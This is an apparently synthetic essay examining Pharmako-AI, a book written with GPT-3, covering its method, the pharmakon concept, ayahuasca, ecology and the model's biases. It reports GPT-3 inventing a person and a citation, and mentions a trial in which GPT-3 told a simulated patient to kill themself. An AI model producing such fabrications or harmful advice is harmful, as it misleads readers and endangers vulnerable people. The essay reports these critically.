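# The ideas in K Allado-McDowell's Pharmako-AI: language, ecology, plant medicine and cybernetics

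## How the book was written, and how it is introduced

*Pharmako-AI* is a book of essays, stories and poems that the Californian writer and musician K Allado-McDowell wrote with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it continue any text it is given. The writing took two weeks in the summer of 2020, the first summer of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ignota Books, a London publisher, published the book that November, and Gray Area, an arts organisation in San Francisco, hosted the American launch online on 1 April 2021. The 17 chapters appear in the order they were written and cover topics including climate change, cyberpunk fiction, the ethics of AI and the psychoactive Amazonian brew ayahuasca. The title combines "AI" with *pharmakon*, a Greek word that can mean both remedy and poison.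 It is also a tribute to the poet Dale Pendell, whose *Pharmako* books are about psychoactive drugs.

Allado-McDowell has given two answers about what kind of book *Pharmako-AI* is. In an interview in The Wire Science's *What it's Like to Write a Book With an AI*, they recommended reading it as science fiction with roots in Californian spirituality, and said they could not claim "philosophical validity" for its ideas. But they told Lidia Zuin, in an interview included in the review collection *K Allado-McDowell* (2022), that it qualifies as philosophy "in that it produces concepts". The two answers are compatible, because an author can produce concepts without claiming that they are valid.

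### The writer and the model

Allado-McDowell, who uses they/them pronouns, founded the Artists + Machine Intelligence program at Google AI, which brought artists and philosophers together with machine learning researchers. They record music under the name Qenric and co-edited *The Atlas of Anomalous AI* with Ben Vickers, a co-founder of Ignota. In Mackereth's podcast interview *K Allado-McDowell on technology, psychedelics and healing*, they call themself a product of the San Francisco Bay Area, including its clichés. They were a student when the dot-com boom pushed up rents, and they watched independent bands lose their living as music went online. They remember those years as a mixture of new technology, psychedelic drugs and utopian hopes, which the book also combines.

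Allado-McDowell got access to GPT-3 early, while OpenAI was still restricting it. In a 2023 conversation with the writer Erik Davis, published by DoubleBlind, they said they had taken four months off from a job in AI research to finish a science fiction novel. Then they started experimenting with the model, and two weeks of those experiments became a different book, Pharmako-AI.

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The choice is partly random, so the same prompt (the text a person gives the model to continue) can produce many different continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Machine Dreaming* (2021), Georgiana Cojocaru advises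 a low temperature for translation and a higher one for speculative writing.

The probabilities come from training, for which OpenAI drew on a collection of 499 billion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from digitised books and Wikipedia. Dawn Chan points out in Bookforum's *OK, Computer* that OpenAI did not disclose what was in two of the book collections, so readers cannot tell whether a phrase comes more from pulp fiction or from presidential addresses.

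A program like GPT-3 has no separate store of facts to check its sentences against, so it can make things up, and the book contains at least one good example. GPT-3 mentions a "friend" called Itaru Tsuchiya. Allado-McDowell told Zuin that they believe the model made him up because a person of that name was likely to appear at that point in the text. They later came across a real Itaru Tsuchiya, who had written about orchids as bonsai for a 1960 enthusiasts' publication, but the shared name was a coincidence.

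### From prompt to page

Allado-McDowell began each chapter by typing a prompt, such as a diary entry, a question about science fiction or a fragment of a dream. They say these prompts were 100 to 3,000 words long. GPT-3 then generated a continuation. If it interested them, they let it run until it stopped developing or gave them a new thought. If it didn't, they cut it back or threw it away, which they call pruning, and tried again, sometimes adding a few words to hint at the direction they wanted. The text they kept became part of the next prompt, along with anything they wrote in reply.

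Allado-McDowell also made it a rule to treat the exchange as a recorded conversation, so once they had settled on a prompt and picked the best response, they could not change either one.

The upper figure for the prompts, 3,000 words, is more than GPT-3 could process in 2020. Its limit was 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words of English, including the response. Either the figure is inexact, or on the longer chapters the model was continuing the end of a text whose opening it could no longer use.

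The book prints the human's words in a bold serif typeface and the machine's in a plain sans serif. Readers need this to tell the two apart, because Allado-McDowell sometimes begins a sentence that GPT-3 finishes, and both use "I". Drew Zeiba, another reviewer in *K Allado-McDowell*, found that this shared first person added to the book's uncanny effect.

It also has a plain explanation, which the first chapter illustrates. Allado-McDowell opens with five paragraphs about a camping trip on the coast near Big Sur, the last of them about an elephant seal basking on the rocks. Later, GPT-3 produces the phrase "my favorite animal, the elephant seal". Elvia Wilk's *'Pharmako-AI' and the Possibilities of Machine Creativity* (The Atlantic, 2021) reports that GPT-3 "has a favorite animal". It would be more exact to say that the prompt contained a first-person narrator and an elephant seal, and the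 model kept both in its continuation.

In a note at the front of *Pharmako-AI*, Allado-McDowell explains that GPT-3 "started with a clean slate" each session, and that only their own memory lasted from chapter to chapter. According to Davis, who reviewed the book in his newsletter Burning Shore, Allado-McDowell held one session a day and made each into a chapter. Images from the day's text entered their thoughts and dreams, and they typed some of those images back in. So when a motif returns in a later chapter, either Allado-McDowell brought it back or the model generated it anew.

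### Why Allado-McDowell calls this cybernetic

Cybernetics is the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, and its name comes from *kybernētēs*, the Greek for steersman. Feedback means that information about the result of one action shapes the next. A steersman turns the rudder, sees how far the bow has swung, and adjusts the rudder accordingly, so each turn can correct errors in the one before.

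The writing sessions fit this description fairly well. The writer enters a prompt, compares GPT's continuation with what they were hoping for, and uses the comparison to decide what to cut and what to type next. Allado-McDowell draws the parallel in the chapter "Follow the Sound of the Axe", where they, rather than GPT, call the model a "language-ship" and add that "it must be steered consciously". They told The Wire Science's interviewer that the process felt like steering a canoe down a river in a dark cave, and in a conversation that Cojocaru cites they compared it to feeding a slot machine. Even the slot machine comparison leaves room for steering, because a player who can pull the lever as often as they like and keep only the payouts they want has a good deal of control.

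The comparison with a ship's pilot is weakest on destination, because a pilot knows the port. Allado-McDowell says they were looking for outputs that "resonated with and expanded on" their own ideas, and those ideas were changing as the work went on.

That matters more for the slower loop, which ran overnight through the writer's head. Pruning pulls the text back when it wanders, but the overnight loop could amplify. An image that struck the writer on Monday was more likely to be in Tuesday's prompt, and therefore in Tuesday's output. Gaian Systems' *The Infra-Human*, an essay on the book's ecological thought, concludes that because the model has no memory, its recurring terms and images come from Allado-McDowell's own patterns of thought and reinforce them.

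For some years Allado-McDowell had privately used the hand axe as an emblem of how technology shapes the human mind, and then GPT-3 generated the same image. In a podcast conversation quoted in HOLO's *K Allado-McDowell on the Surprises of Co-Writing a Book with AI*, they described their reaction as "Wow" and said it almost felt as if the AI were reflecting things they had put into the text subconsciously. They may be right, since a prompt about tools, language and evolution carries plenty of cues. But the hand axe is also a stock example in writing about early technology and thought, so a model trained on that writing could have produced it without any subconscious cues. One striking match is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

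One of the book's main subjects came from a conversation Allado-McDowell had with a friend partway through the writing. Allado-McDowell described their idea that evolution stores intelligence in the bodies of animals, and the friend pointed them to biosemiotics, the study of how living things make and read signs. Allado-McDowell then read some of Jakob von Uexküll, whose work the field builds on, and used his terms in the book.

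### The missing women of the twelfth chapter

The twelfth chapter shows most clearly how the writer steers the text, because the writer tries to correct a fault there and only partly succeeds.

Allado-McDowell had noticed that almost everyone named in the book so far was a man. They open by asking "Why haven't GPT or I drawn out the contributions of women" to a field in which so many women had worked. GPT-3's continuation affirms the criticism with a reference to "witnessing these biases" and expresses regret for the lost story of "the grandmothers of GPT" and "the grandmothers of cybernetics". Shortly afterwards the text becomes a poem that begins "My grandfather was a machine."

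Allado-McDowell could have pruned the poem but kept it and responded, "I experience the absence of women and non-binary people." A few lines later, GPT-3 generates the question "Why is it so hard to generate names of women?" and then another about why it is so easy to generate men.

Chan describes GPT-3 at this point as "chastened", and the exchange does read that way, but the model retained nothing from the earlier chapters when the twelfth session began, so it could not have been reacting to biases in them. It had only Allado-McDowell's statement that women were missing. Apology, regret and a rueful question are all probable continuations of a text that raises such a complaint.

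Because every session started fresh, the model could not build up a habit of naming men from chapter to chapter. The bias had to come from what persisted between sessions, namely the training data and Allado-McDowell, who wrote the prompts and chose among the responses. Allado-McDowell is therefore fair to write "GPT or I" in the opening question.

The training data surely contributed to GPT-3's failure to name individual women. OpenAI's own researchers reported that the model retains the biases of the text it learned from, as Beatrice Bottomley notes in a piece reprinted in *K Allado-McDowell*. GPT-3 had no general difficulty with names, and had mentioned the ethnobotanist Richard Evans Schultes unprompted. But when the subject was women, it produced "grandmothers" and no individual names. Allado-McDowell supplied the names Octavia E. Butler and Donna Haraway, which Chan credits to the exchange.

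One of the grandmothers of cybernetics was Janet Freed, who worked on the Macy conferences, the meetings of the 1940s and 1950s where the field took shape. The American Philosophical Society's *Janet Freed and Women's Work in the History of Cybernetics* quotes one participant, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie, calling her "amanuensis, secretary, editor, and general factotum", while another, Heinz von Foerster, remembered "a most remarkable lady stenographer". Someone recorded as a stenographer will seldom appear in a list of the field's founders, and a program that predicts text from such records will tend to repeat the omission.

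In *Artificial Fiction*, Chi Rainer Bornfree (2022) is unimpressed by another of GPT-3's replies on the same problem, calling it "a formula". The reply, written "as a cybernetic writer", expresses an interest in using GPT to make a literature that centres the experiences of women and non-binary people. Its speaker is someone who uses GPT, because the model was continuing Allado-McDowell's text from Allado-McDowell's position, and it reworded their own commitment as a programme. Bornfree goes on to ask whether the bias a model has absorbed could also become a cure. In this chapter, any cure came from Allado-McDowell, although GPT-3's grandfather poem made the problem much easier to see.

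The episode is a weak test of GPT-3 because it is a single exchange, and a blunter prompt, such as a request for ten women who contributed to cybernetics, might well have brought out names. It is better evidence about steering. Allado-McDowell could change the topic and tone immediately with a sentence, but what the model tended to produce within that topic depended on its training, which no prompt could alter. That is why the grandfather appeared within a few lines of the grandmothers. Steering also requires the writer to notice the drift, and Allado-McDowell took eleven chapters to notice it.

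### How much the machine wrote, and how much the human edited

Reviewers disagree about how much of the book GPT-3 wrote. Chan writes that a person wrote "only about half" of it. Davis writes that Allado-McDowell handed over "the bulk of its pages" to the model, and that pages often go by before the human returns. Neither gives a count, though the typefaces would make counting easy. The balance may differ considerably between chapters, since the prompts varied widely in length.

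A word count would be a limited measure of who contributed what, because it would miss everything Allado-McDowell discarded and give a sentence that changes the direction of the conversation the same weight as one that fills it out. Chan observes that it is almost always the human who introduces a dramatically new topic or steps in when GPT-3 veers too far off track. For Cojocaru, this means the book has a clear composer and editor, and therefore someone who is accountable for it. The cover of the first edition fits her view, since it carried only Allado-McDowell's name. The bookshop After 8 Books lists the 2024 edition, published by cosmogenesis, under both Allado-McDowell and GPT-3.

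Allado-McDowell has given conflicting accounts of the editing. In the 2023 conversation they said, "I didn't go back and edit any of the text". In the book's note they say that they adjusted the formatting in some cases and corrected "a few minor spelling and grammar mistakes", but that the texts are otherwise unedited. The note deserves more trust, because it is more specific and dates from the time of publication. They made the later remark while contrasting the book with their subsequent *Air Age Blueprint*, in which they allowed themself to rewrite, collage and rearrange, and a few spelling corrections are minor compared with those changes.

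"Unedited" could also mislead readers because it applies only to the text after Allado-McDowell had accepted it. Before that, they chose among responses and cut them short, which most people would also call editing.

### Okojie's introduction and the aim of autonomy

Irenosen Okojie, a Nigerian British fiction writer, wrote the introduction. She won the 2020 AKO Caine Prize for "Grace Jones", a story in her collection *Nudibranch*, and her first novel, *Butterfly Fish*, won a Betty Trask Award. She came to the book as a storyteller with no stake in the AI industry.

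The full introduction does not seem to be available outside the book. The publisher, Ignota, prints a short statement by Okojie among the endorsements on its page for *Pharmako-AI*, without saying whether it comes from the introduction. Okojie praises the book as profound, experimental and technologically advanced. She writes of "coalitions between man, technology and space" and says the work has the power "to reconstitute ideas of writing, collaboration and process". The statement does not cover what GPT-3 contributed or whether it should be called a collaborator.

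Wilk writes that, according to "the book's introduction", Allado-McDowell aimed to give the AI as much autonomy as possible. She does not say whose text she means. The author's note on composition describes the typefaces, the pruning, the corrections and the clean slate, but does not mention this goal, so Okojie's introduction is the more likely source, though this is an inference.

Whoever wrote it, the stated aim of autonomy fits awkwardly with a method that Allado-McDowell calls steering, unless autonomy is meant in a narrow sense. Allado-McDowell did not rewrite GPT-3's sentences, often let it run for pages, and left in passages that reflected badly on the project, including the grandfather poem. The model determined the wording within each continuation, but Allado-McDowell decided which continuations to keep, where each one stopped and what came next. How tight that control was depends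 largely on how many continuations they discarded, and the note on composition gives no figure.

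## AI as poison and remedy, and the example of ayahuasca

In the Good Robot podcast interview *Technology, Psychedelics and Healing with K Allado-McDowell*, Allado-McDowell says that GPT-3 seemed to be "having a psychoactive effect on my mind". They already had a word for such things, *pharmakon*, from the books on psychoactive plants by Dale Pendell, to whom they dedicated *Pharmako-AI*. They explain that a *pharmakon* can be "a poison, a cure and a scapegoat simultaneously".

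The connection to Plato and Jacques Derrida comes from reviewers. Chan writes in Bookforum that the title "conjures" Derrida's reflections on Plato, Davis in Burning Shore recommends Derrida's essay "Plato's Pharmacy", and Bornfree brings up Derrida when discussing the model's biases. None of them quotes a passage in which Allado-McDowell or GPT-3 names either philosopher. The connection is still good, because Plato was arguing about a technology for writing.

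### Writing as a drug for memory

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people who can look things up will stop exercising their memories, so writing will remind them of things but not help them remember. He also expects them to read a great deal without a teacher and seem wise while understanding little. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions because it only repeats itself.

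Derrida's essay, first published in 1968, starts with a translation problem. A translator who has Theuth offer a "remedy" hides that the Greek word can also mean "poison", which is roughly what Thamus thinks writing is. Derrida argues that Plato cannot keep the two meanings apart. Plato contrasts dead writing with living knowledge, yet he describes living knowledge as written in the soul. If memory already resembles writing, writing cannot simply be a poison that reaches it from outside.

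The scapegoat comes from a related word, *pharmakos*, a person a Greek city drove out to cleanse itself. Derrida links the two words, although *pharmakos* does not occur in the *Phaedrus*. For Allado-McDowell, people make AI a scapegoat when they use the excuse "the AI did it". They told The Good Robot that they put only their own name on the cover to take responsibility for the words, though they admitted that two names would also have been hard to fit. By that reasoning, crediting GPT-3 as an author of the 2024 edition was a step backwards.

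Thamus's complaint about seeming wise fits *Pharmako-AI* better than his complaint about memory, because GPT-3 retained nothing between sessions and Allado-McDowell had to do the remembering. Cojocaru, in a passage reprinted in *K Allado-McDowell*, found that GPT-3's text was often too general to summarise, and she wondered whether she had to read any meaning into it. Thamus's worry applies to a reader who feels instructed by such a passage but could not say what it taught them.

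The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who studied with Derrida, extended the argument to technology in general. He argued that people have always stored memory and thought outside their bodies, in tools, writing and recordings, and that this can enrich thinking as long as they take an active part in it. He warned that if the process were automated, people could eventually lose the ability to think, and would be open to manipulation by the companies that own the machines.

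Saum-Pascual (2026), in *Lost in the Fields*, applies this warning to writing with AI. She argues that writers used to reflect in the gap between having a thought and seeing it in writing. Predictive software closes that gap by offering words before the thought is finished, so writers may slowly learn to write as the machine does. She wrote parts of the essay with ChatGPT to see what would happen. It added a Latin American novelist she had not asked about and got Stiegler "quite wrong" when simplifying him. She caught both problems, so she could evidently still judge the output critically, but one essay cannot show the effects of writing this way for years.

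Allado-McDowell's later habits are more suggestive. In *K Allado-McDowell in conversation with Dawn Chan*, from spring 2022, they said they had begun using the model much like a word processor. They now imagined in advance which structures would produce good generated text, and left gaps for it in their outlines. For *Amor Cringe*, the novella that followed *Pharmako-AI*, they dropped the two typefaces and "intentionally lost track" of who had written what. Planning a chapter around what a model does well is a mild case of the model changing how the writer works. It may also be ordinary craft, like a composer writing for the strengths of a particular instrument.

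### Pendell's Poison Path

Pendell called his approach to psychoactive plants the Poison Path. In the interview *On the Poison Path* (Strauss, Wilson and Pendell, 2002), given shortly before the second of his three *Pharmako* books appeared, he traces the project to a 1960s plan for "A Poet's Guide to Drugs". He would immerse himself in each substance and let it affect the style of the section about it, expecting the style to reveal more than anything he thought to say. The method seems to have worked at least once, since he reports that the chapters on stimulants came out longest and most prosaic.

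He jokingly called the method "iatropathic", meaning the doctor takes the medicine. But he also wanted it to be informed. He placed himself between scientists who reduce everything to "nothing but" matter and a New Age outlook so superstitious that it "loses critical ability and the value of testing".

*Pharmako-AI* follows the same plan with a different substance. The writer takes it, and the book records its effect on the writing. Allado-McDowell credited Pendell as an inspiration and told DoubleBlind's audience that they had once seen him bring out the several voices in his work at a reading in Seattle.

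### What the book claims for ayahuasca

Ayahuasca usually combines the leaves of *Psychotria viridis* with a vine, *Banisteriopsis caapi*. The leaves contain DMT, which causes visions but does very little when swallowed alone, because an enzyme in the gut and liver breaks it down. Compounds in the vine block that enzyme. The vine is also the main cause of vomiting, which Western researchers tend to list as a side effect but many Amazonian healers regard as part of the treatment. According to the review *Beyond the Psychoactive Effects of Ayahuasca*, a common name for the brew is *purga*, and some healers consider a batch bad medicine if it brings visions without purging. In several Amazonian traditions, illness comes from harmful spirits or objects lodged in the body, and vomiting expels them.

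Ayahuasca appears early in the book, in "The Language of Plants". One passage says that humanity must find new ways to communicate with the planet, and that some people expect computers to provide them. The speaker agrees, but calls ayahuasca "a more humane way of bringing about this new consciousness". Gaian Systems reads the chapter as both authors endorsing Amazonian ceremony, though it is uncertain whether Allado-McDowell or GPT-3 wrote the passage.

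The passage's only support for "more humane" is that ayahuasca does this "in a natural way", which is a weak reason because datura is natural too, and Pendell thought it one of the most dangerous plants that shamans use. A stronger reason would be that a drinker at a ceremony has an experienced healer and other people in the room, while someone at a keyboard may be alone, but that would favour the ceremony rather than the plants. Ayahuasca could also change how someone feels about a forest, and do some good that way, without the person receiving any communication from the forest.

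"The Poison Path", a later chapter named after Pendell's method, draws on Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a given species perceives it. His best-known example is the tick, which perceives little more than a mammal's smell, its warmth and the feel of its skin. Allado-McDowell introduces Uexküll's terms and GPT-3 elaborates on them. The chapter's main claim is that plant medicines may be "an antidote to the poisons of the human Umwelt". Davis quotes the phrase in Burning Shore and attributes it to "the author(s)", so it is again unclear whether Allado-McDowell or GPT-3 wrote it.

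It is hard to see how an Umwelt in Uexküll's sense could be poisonous in this way. It depends on a species' senses, so an Amazonian healer and a Californian software engineer have much the same one, and ayahuasca cannot give either of them a new sense. GPT-3 comes closer to the apparent meaning in the twelfth chapter, where it generates the phrase "the Western medium of consciousness, the modernist Umwelt". There the poison is a culture that treats the living world as raw material. People can change a culture, and a drug experience might help some of them to do so. But then the word "human" is wrong, because only part of the species has these habits.

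Dennis McKenna, an American ethnopharmacologist, had already expressed similar ecological hopes in *Ayahuasca and human destiny* (2005). He argued that ayahuasca had "developed a strategy to broadcast its message to a wider world" because of the urgent need to avert ecological catastrophe, and presented this as personal reflection after a lifetime of research. In crediting the plant with a strategy, McKenna goes further than "The Language of Plants", which treats the brew as a means that people can use. The chapter adds the comparison with computers.

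McKenna's claim competes with a more ordinary explanation. *Beyond the Psychoactive Effects of Ayahuasca* attributes the brew's global popularity to visitors seeking visions, and people who travel to a threatened rainforest to drink it are probably already thinking about ecological catastrophe. *Pharmako-AI* has a similar problem. When a writer grieving over extinction prompts GPT-3 and gets back a text about extinction, we learn little about what the model would have produced for someone else. In both cases, it would help to know what people without these concerns receive.

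### How far the comparison with a drug holds

GPT-3 served Allado-McDowell as a remedy by letting them see their own thinking from outside. In the third chapter they write of standing outside their model of themself and seeing it "through the eyes of another". They told The Wire Science that GPT-3 worked as a "magnifying lens" on their thought and sometimes drew out "an unstated subtext" in what they had typed. This could happen because a continuation takes an idea further than its author had, and the author may then recognise where the idea was heading, or recoil from it.

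The poison came from the same process. "The deeper I went into this configuration, the more dangerous it felt," Allado-McDowell said in that interview, because what they saw was influencing their beliefs and their understanding of themself. Cojocaru notes that in "Follow the Sound of the Axe" they observe GPT-3's rhetorical patterns getting into their thinking. Wilk reports that at the British launch they recalled asking themself, "Is this real? Am I just talking to myself?"

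These effects make GPT-3 a less reliable lens on the self. If it was changing Allado-McDowell's beliefs while seeming to reveal them, some of what they discovered in themself may have come from the model. The evidence for either effect is also one person's account of an intense fortnight during a pandemic, when isolation alone could have caused strange dreams and unsettled convictions. Still, *pharmakon* is a good word for what they describe, because they could hardly have had the remedy without the risk.

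Dose would correspond to how much generated text a person takes in, and how quickly. Pendell advised starting with a small amount of an unfamiliar substance, waiting several days and then doubling it. Allado-McDowell did a session every day for two weeks, which they have called a "fugue of GPT-immersion". That was reckless by Pendell's standard, but nobody knew the right dose of GPT-3 in 2020, just as Albert Hofmann didn't know the right dose of LSD when he first tried it. Pendell told the story of how Hofmann took what he thought was a tenth of an active dose and had an overwhelming trip.

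Pendell's account of opiates suggests another risk. He compares the body's receptors to mailboxes that the drug locks. The body puts up more mailboxes, the user needs more of the drug to lock them, and when the user stops, all the locks come off at once. A writer who relied on a model for long enough might find unaided writing harder than before. This is only an analogy for now, but such a loss would be a version of Stiegler's fear.

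Ritual would correspond to the rules around the writing, such as holding one session a day and never altering a response after accepting it. Allado-McDowell told Chan that the question is which structures to build around a random process "in order to produce more meaning", and that ritual can help with this. They compared the model to a shuffled tarot deck and said that the randomness, more than the AI, served as an oracle. But rituals around strong drugs also protect people. Pendell describes a custom in Ecuador for taking brugmansia, a dangerous relative of datura. A person took it only a couple of times in a lifetime, in a hut built for the purpose, while family and friends kept watch in shifts. Allado-McDowell's rules were meant to produce meaning, and nobody kept watch during the sessions.

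Pruning and purging both get rid of something unwanted, but they aren't equivalent, because pruning removes words only from the page, and by then the writer has read them.

The comparison with a drug fails in at least two ways. A drug acts on the body whether or not the user agrees with it, while a reader can stop at any sentence, check it and reject it. The effect of a text also depends on its content, so no number of words is reliably safe, and one sentence could do more harm than two weeks of musings about hyperspace. Davis mentions a trial of GPT-3 as a medical chatbot in which it told a simulated patient to kill themself.

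The other difference is who controls the supply. Healers learned about ayahuasca over generations, and anyone with the right plants and knowledge can brew it. GPT-3 belonged to a company, which decided who could use it and could alter or withdraw it. A book about AI as a *pharmakon* should therefore examine the company as closely as the model.

### Indigenous knowledge and contamination

The critic A.V. Marraccini, in *Silicon Valley Bible*, finds that interest missing from *Pharmako-AI*, *Amor Cringe* and *Air Age Blueprint*, a 2023 work of autofiction about a filmmaker who becomes a shaman's apprentice in Peru. She accuses Allado-McDowell of avoiding postcolonial theory by treating a single New Age culture as if it transcended particular Indigenous uses of ayahuasca. She also objects that Allado-McDowell never seriously asks in these books why the rainforest is burning, or what the tech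 industry's wealth has to do with the poverty of people who live there. She writes that being "at one with Gaia" will not fix that.

Her sharpest example, the Indigenous "puppet characters" who address the protagonist in the rainforest, comes from *Air Age Blueprint*, but *Pharmako-AI* contains something similar. *With K Allado-McDowell and Giselle Beiguelman*, a page from the Brazilian literary festival Flip, reproduces a passage in which GPT-3's narrator questions some greenhouse plants. The plants answer in an unnamed ancient Amazonian dialect, in a voice the narrator remembers from an invented childhood in Brazil. The typeface shows that a machine produced this passage, but Allado-McDowell chose to keep it.

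The vagueness matters because it leaves out so much. *Future Ayahuasca Care Spaces* cites an estimate by the Indigenous scholar Daiara Tukano that the practices now called "ayahuasca" come from 160 nations. *Beyond the Psychoactive Effects of Ayahuasca* reports that Western drinkers often treat a difficult night as a personal blockage, where an Indigenous healer might have seen sorcery. Ideas about cosmic creation and environmental regeneration also tend to get lost, which is unfortunate for a book that presents ayahuasca as a way to reconnect people with the planet.

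Marraccini is less fair when she suggests that material conditions are wholly absent from the book. In the twelfth chapter, GPT-3's text attributes ecological collapse to "a global economy built on a fossil fuel energy regime", and a nearby passage, whose speaker is unclear, refers to cultures that have been "colonized, exploited and erased". Allado-McDowell has also told The Wire Science that they find more inspiration in books such as *Braiding Sweetgrass*, by the Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer, than in most science fiction. But a weaker version of Marraccini's criticism still holds, because a general sentence about exploited cultures leaves out who is exploiting whom, and where. McKenna Academy's *A conversation with Michael Coe* (2024) describes a concrete engagement with material conditions, in which Shipibo-Konibo people in Peru lead a project to restore 20 hectares of degraded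 land, partly so that ayahuasca can be grown there sustainably.

Allado-McDowell set out a different view in February 2023, in the conversation with Davis that DoubleBlind published, though they were discussing *Air Age Blueprint* and not replying to Marraccini. Allado-McDowell argues that no practice is pure. In their view, scientists are projecting when they think peer review keeps their knowledge uncontaminated, and so are seekers when they think lineage does the same for Indigenous knowledge. People raised in modern culture bring it to the ceremony and change what they find there. Allado-McDowell borrows the idea of contamination from the anthropologist Anna Tsing's *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, which is about matsutake, a prized mushroom that grows in damaged forests. They conclude that something valuable can grow in a contaminated place, and that accepting this means giving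 up the claim that "I'm the good one".

This is a good answer to anyone who wants outsiders to leave an authentic tradition untouched. According to *Beyond the Psychoactive Effects of Ayahuasca*, contact with neighbouring and foreign cultures has shaped Peruvian shamanism for centuries, so there may be no untouched version to protect. But Marraccini's complaint is mainly about power and money, which the idea of contamination does little to explain. Even if a visitor and a healer change each other's practice, only the visitor can fly home and publish a book about it.

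Allado-McDowell partly concedes this. They told The Good Robot that people who have a profound experience on psychedelics often try to turn it into a pitch for venture capitalists. They also say that accepting impurity "demands more from us", but they do not explain what more it demands. Tsing's book could have helped here, since she follows the mushroom from the people who pick it, many of them refugees from Southeast Asia, to the buyers in Japan who pay high prices for it. *Pharmako-AI* does not trace a similar supply chain for ayahuasca or GPT-3.

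## Ecological loss and nonhuman intelligence

The first chapter of *Pharmako-AI*, "Hyperspatial Art", opens with the camping trip near Big Sur. Allado-McDowell stays at Limekiln, where nineteenth-century industry cleared an ancient redwood forest in only four years. They hike through the regrown forest and later watch the elephant seal basking on the rocks. They write that when they look at an animal, they see "intelligence about a biome, compressed and extracted by evolution into a living form". A biome is a large natural region and the life in it. Because such forms take millions of years to develop, Allado-McDowell finds it tragic that extinction degrades "the latent space of ecological knowledge".

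### A seal as compressed knowledge

In machine learning, a latent space is a model's compressed internal representation of its data. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to an autoencoder, a kind of neural network with such a space. When an autoencoder is trained on pictures of horses, its first half passes each picture through layers with fewer and fewer units, until it reaches a bottleneck with too few numbers to record every pixel. Training pushes the network to use those numbers for the regularities that horses share. The second half, the decoder, expands the numbers into a picture again. Each picture has a position in the latent space, and decoding a new position can produce a picture of a horse that nobody photographed.

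Compression always leaves something out. In *Designing Neural Media*, Allado-McDowell gives the example of a house, which you can walk around in three dimensions, draw as a flat plan or reduce to its sale price.

Mitchell and Cheney argue that evolution works like the encoder in an autoencoder, compressing information into a genome that the growing embryo decodes. A genome is far too small to list the position and type of every cell in a seal, so each seal has to develop from a more compact set of constraints. This supports Allado-McDowell's comparison, but Mitchell and Cheney describe the genome as a compressed form of the animal, whereas Allado-McDowell describes the animal as a compressed form of its biome. A seal's blubber does reflect the cold of the water, but natural selection keeps only what affects survival and reproduction, so the seal's body is far from a full record of its biome.

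The decoder is also much harder to save than the comparison suggests. Engineers can copy a trained network onto another computer, but Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo has to build its own decoders repeatedly as it grows, starting from a living egg that a mother supplied. Frozen DNA is therefore far from enough to recreate a seal.

The northern elephant seal has already suffered something close to the loss mourned in the chapter. According to *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* (Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues, 2024), commercial sealers killed so many between 1810 and 1860 that by the 1890s people thought the species was extinct. A small group survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico. The species numbered around 350 when it gained legal protection in 1922, and about 225,000 by 2010.

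Its genetic variation recovered much less. The researchers estimated the effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding animals that would account for the variation they found. It fell from about 12,900 before the hunting to 6 during the worst of it, and is 2,600 today. Ecological knowledge, in Allado-McDowell's sense, can therefore disappear without an extinction, and a large population can hide the loss.

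But some of what the seals lost was harmful. In simulations by Hoffman and colleagues, the population crash removed many damaging mutations, and the team found no link between inbreeding and body mass, blubber thickness or disease in living seals. However, *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal*, based on 260 modern and 8 historical genomes, reports that inbreeding and faulty genes reduced the fitness of breeding males and females, and made females perform worse on their foraging migrations. The word "intelligence" describes only the adaptations in a genome, which also preserves accidents.

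### GPT-3's library and the planet Gaia

GPT-3 generated the part that follows the elephant seal passage, as Chan notes in Bookforum. This text is a proposal to save "those smarts" as people save books, in an "intelligence library" that would also hold what the ocean remembers about staying in balance with other living things. People could then build a new science, closer to the lessons of living things and "the life of the planet, Gaia".

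Gaia is the Earth regarded as one self-regulating living system, an idea that the chemist James Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. The idea gives weaker support to saving the elephant seal than GPT-3's text implies, because microbes do far more than seals to regulate the atmosphere and oceans. The planet could keep regulating itself without seals, so the case for saving them needs another basis.

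A little later, GPT-3's text calls the loss of species a crisis because it points to "an emergent danger to awareness", namely an "impoverished, shrunken notion of self". If this means human awareness, an insect that dies out before anyone has noticed it is no loss to us, which can't be what a grieving naturalist wants to say. If it means the animals' own awareness, the argument is better, but then their deaths are bad in their own right, whether or not they point to a wider danger. Allado-McDowell's original reason, that each species holds knowledge that took millions of years to accumulate, is clearer than either reading.

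The continuation also describes climate change as "the dysgenic reproduction of the species". "Dysgenic" is a eugenics term for the supposed deterioration of a population's heredity. It is an ugly and inaccurate word for climate change, but Allado-McDowell left it in.

Near its end, the chapter contains a demand that culture "be refactored around the fundamental preservation of awareness", with laws to protect life and equity across species. It is uncertain whether Allado-McDowell or GPT-3 wrote this passage. In *On Neural Media*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, Allado-McDowell (2025) more concretely describes legislation that draws on Indigenous ideas to grant forests legal personhood, citing Ecuador.

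In that talk, Allado-McDowell also describes an opera they are writing. Its first act consists of 200,000 names, covering every extinct species that palaeobiologists have recorded, and its second act adds a name whenever another species dies out. They would like to carve the names in stone for people thousands of years from now. A name captures little of a species, much as the sale price in their own example captures little of a house. But names are enough for the monument, which is meant to show that people knew what was there.

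### The Oxford paper that was not from Oxford

GPT-3's text cites a paper as evidence that others share its view. According to the text, scientists at Oxford, including the Nobel Prize-winning chemist John Polanyi, argued "just a few weeks ago" for a "Global Apollo Program". The text also includes a quotation in which the programme would coordinate research into the drivers of climate change, including the "biological components of the Earth system".

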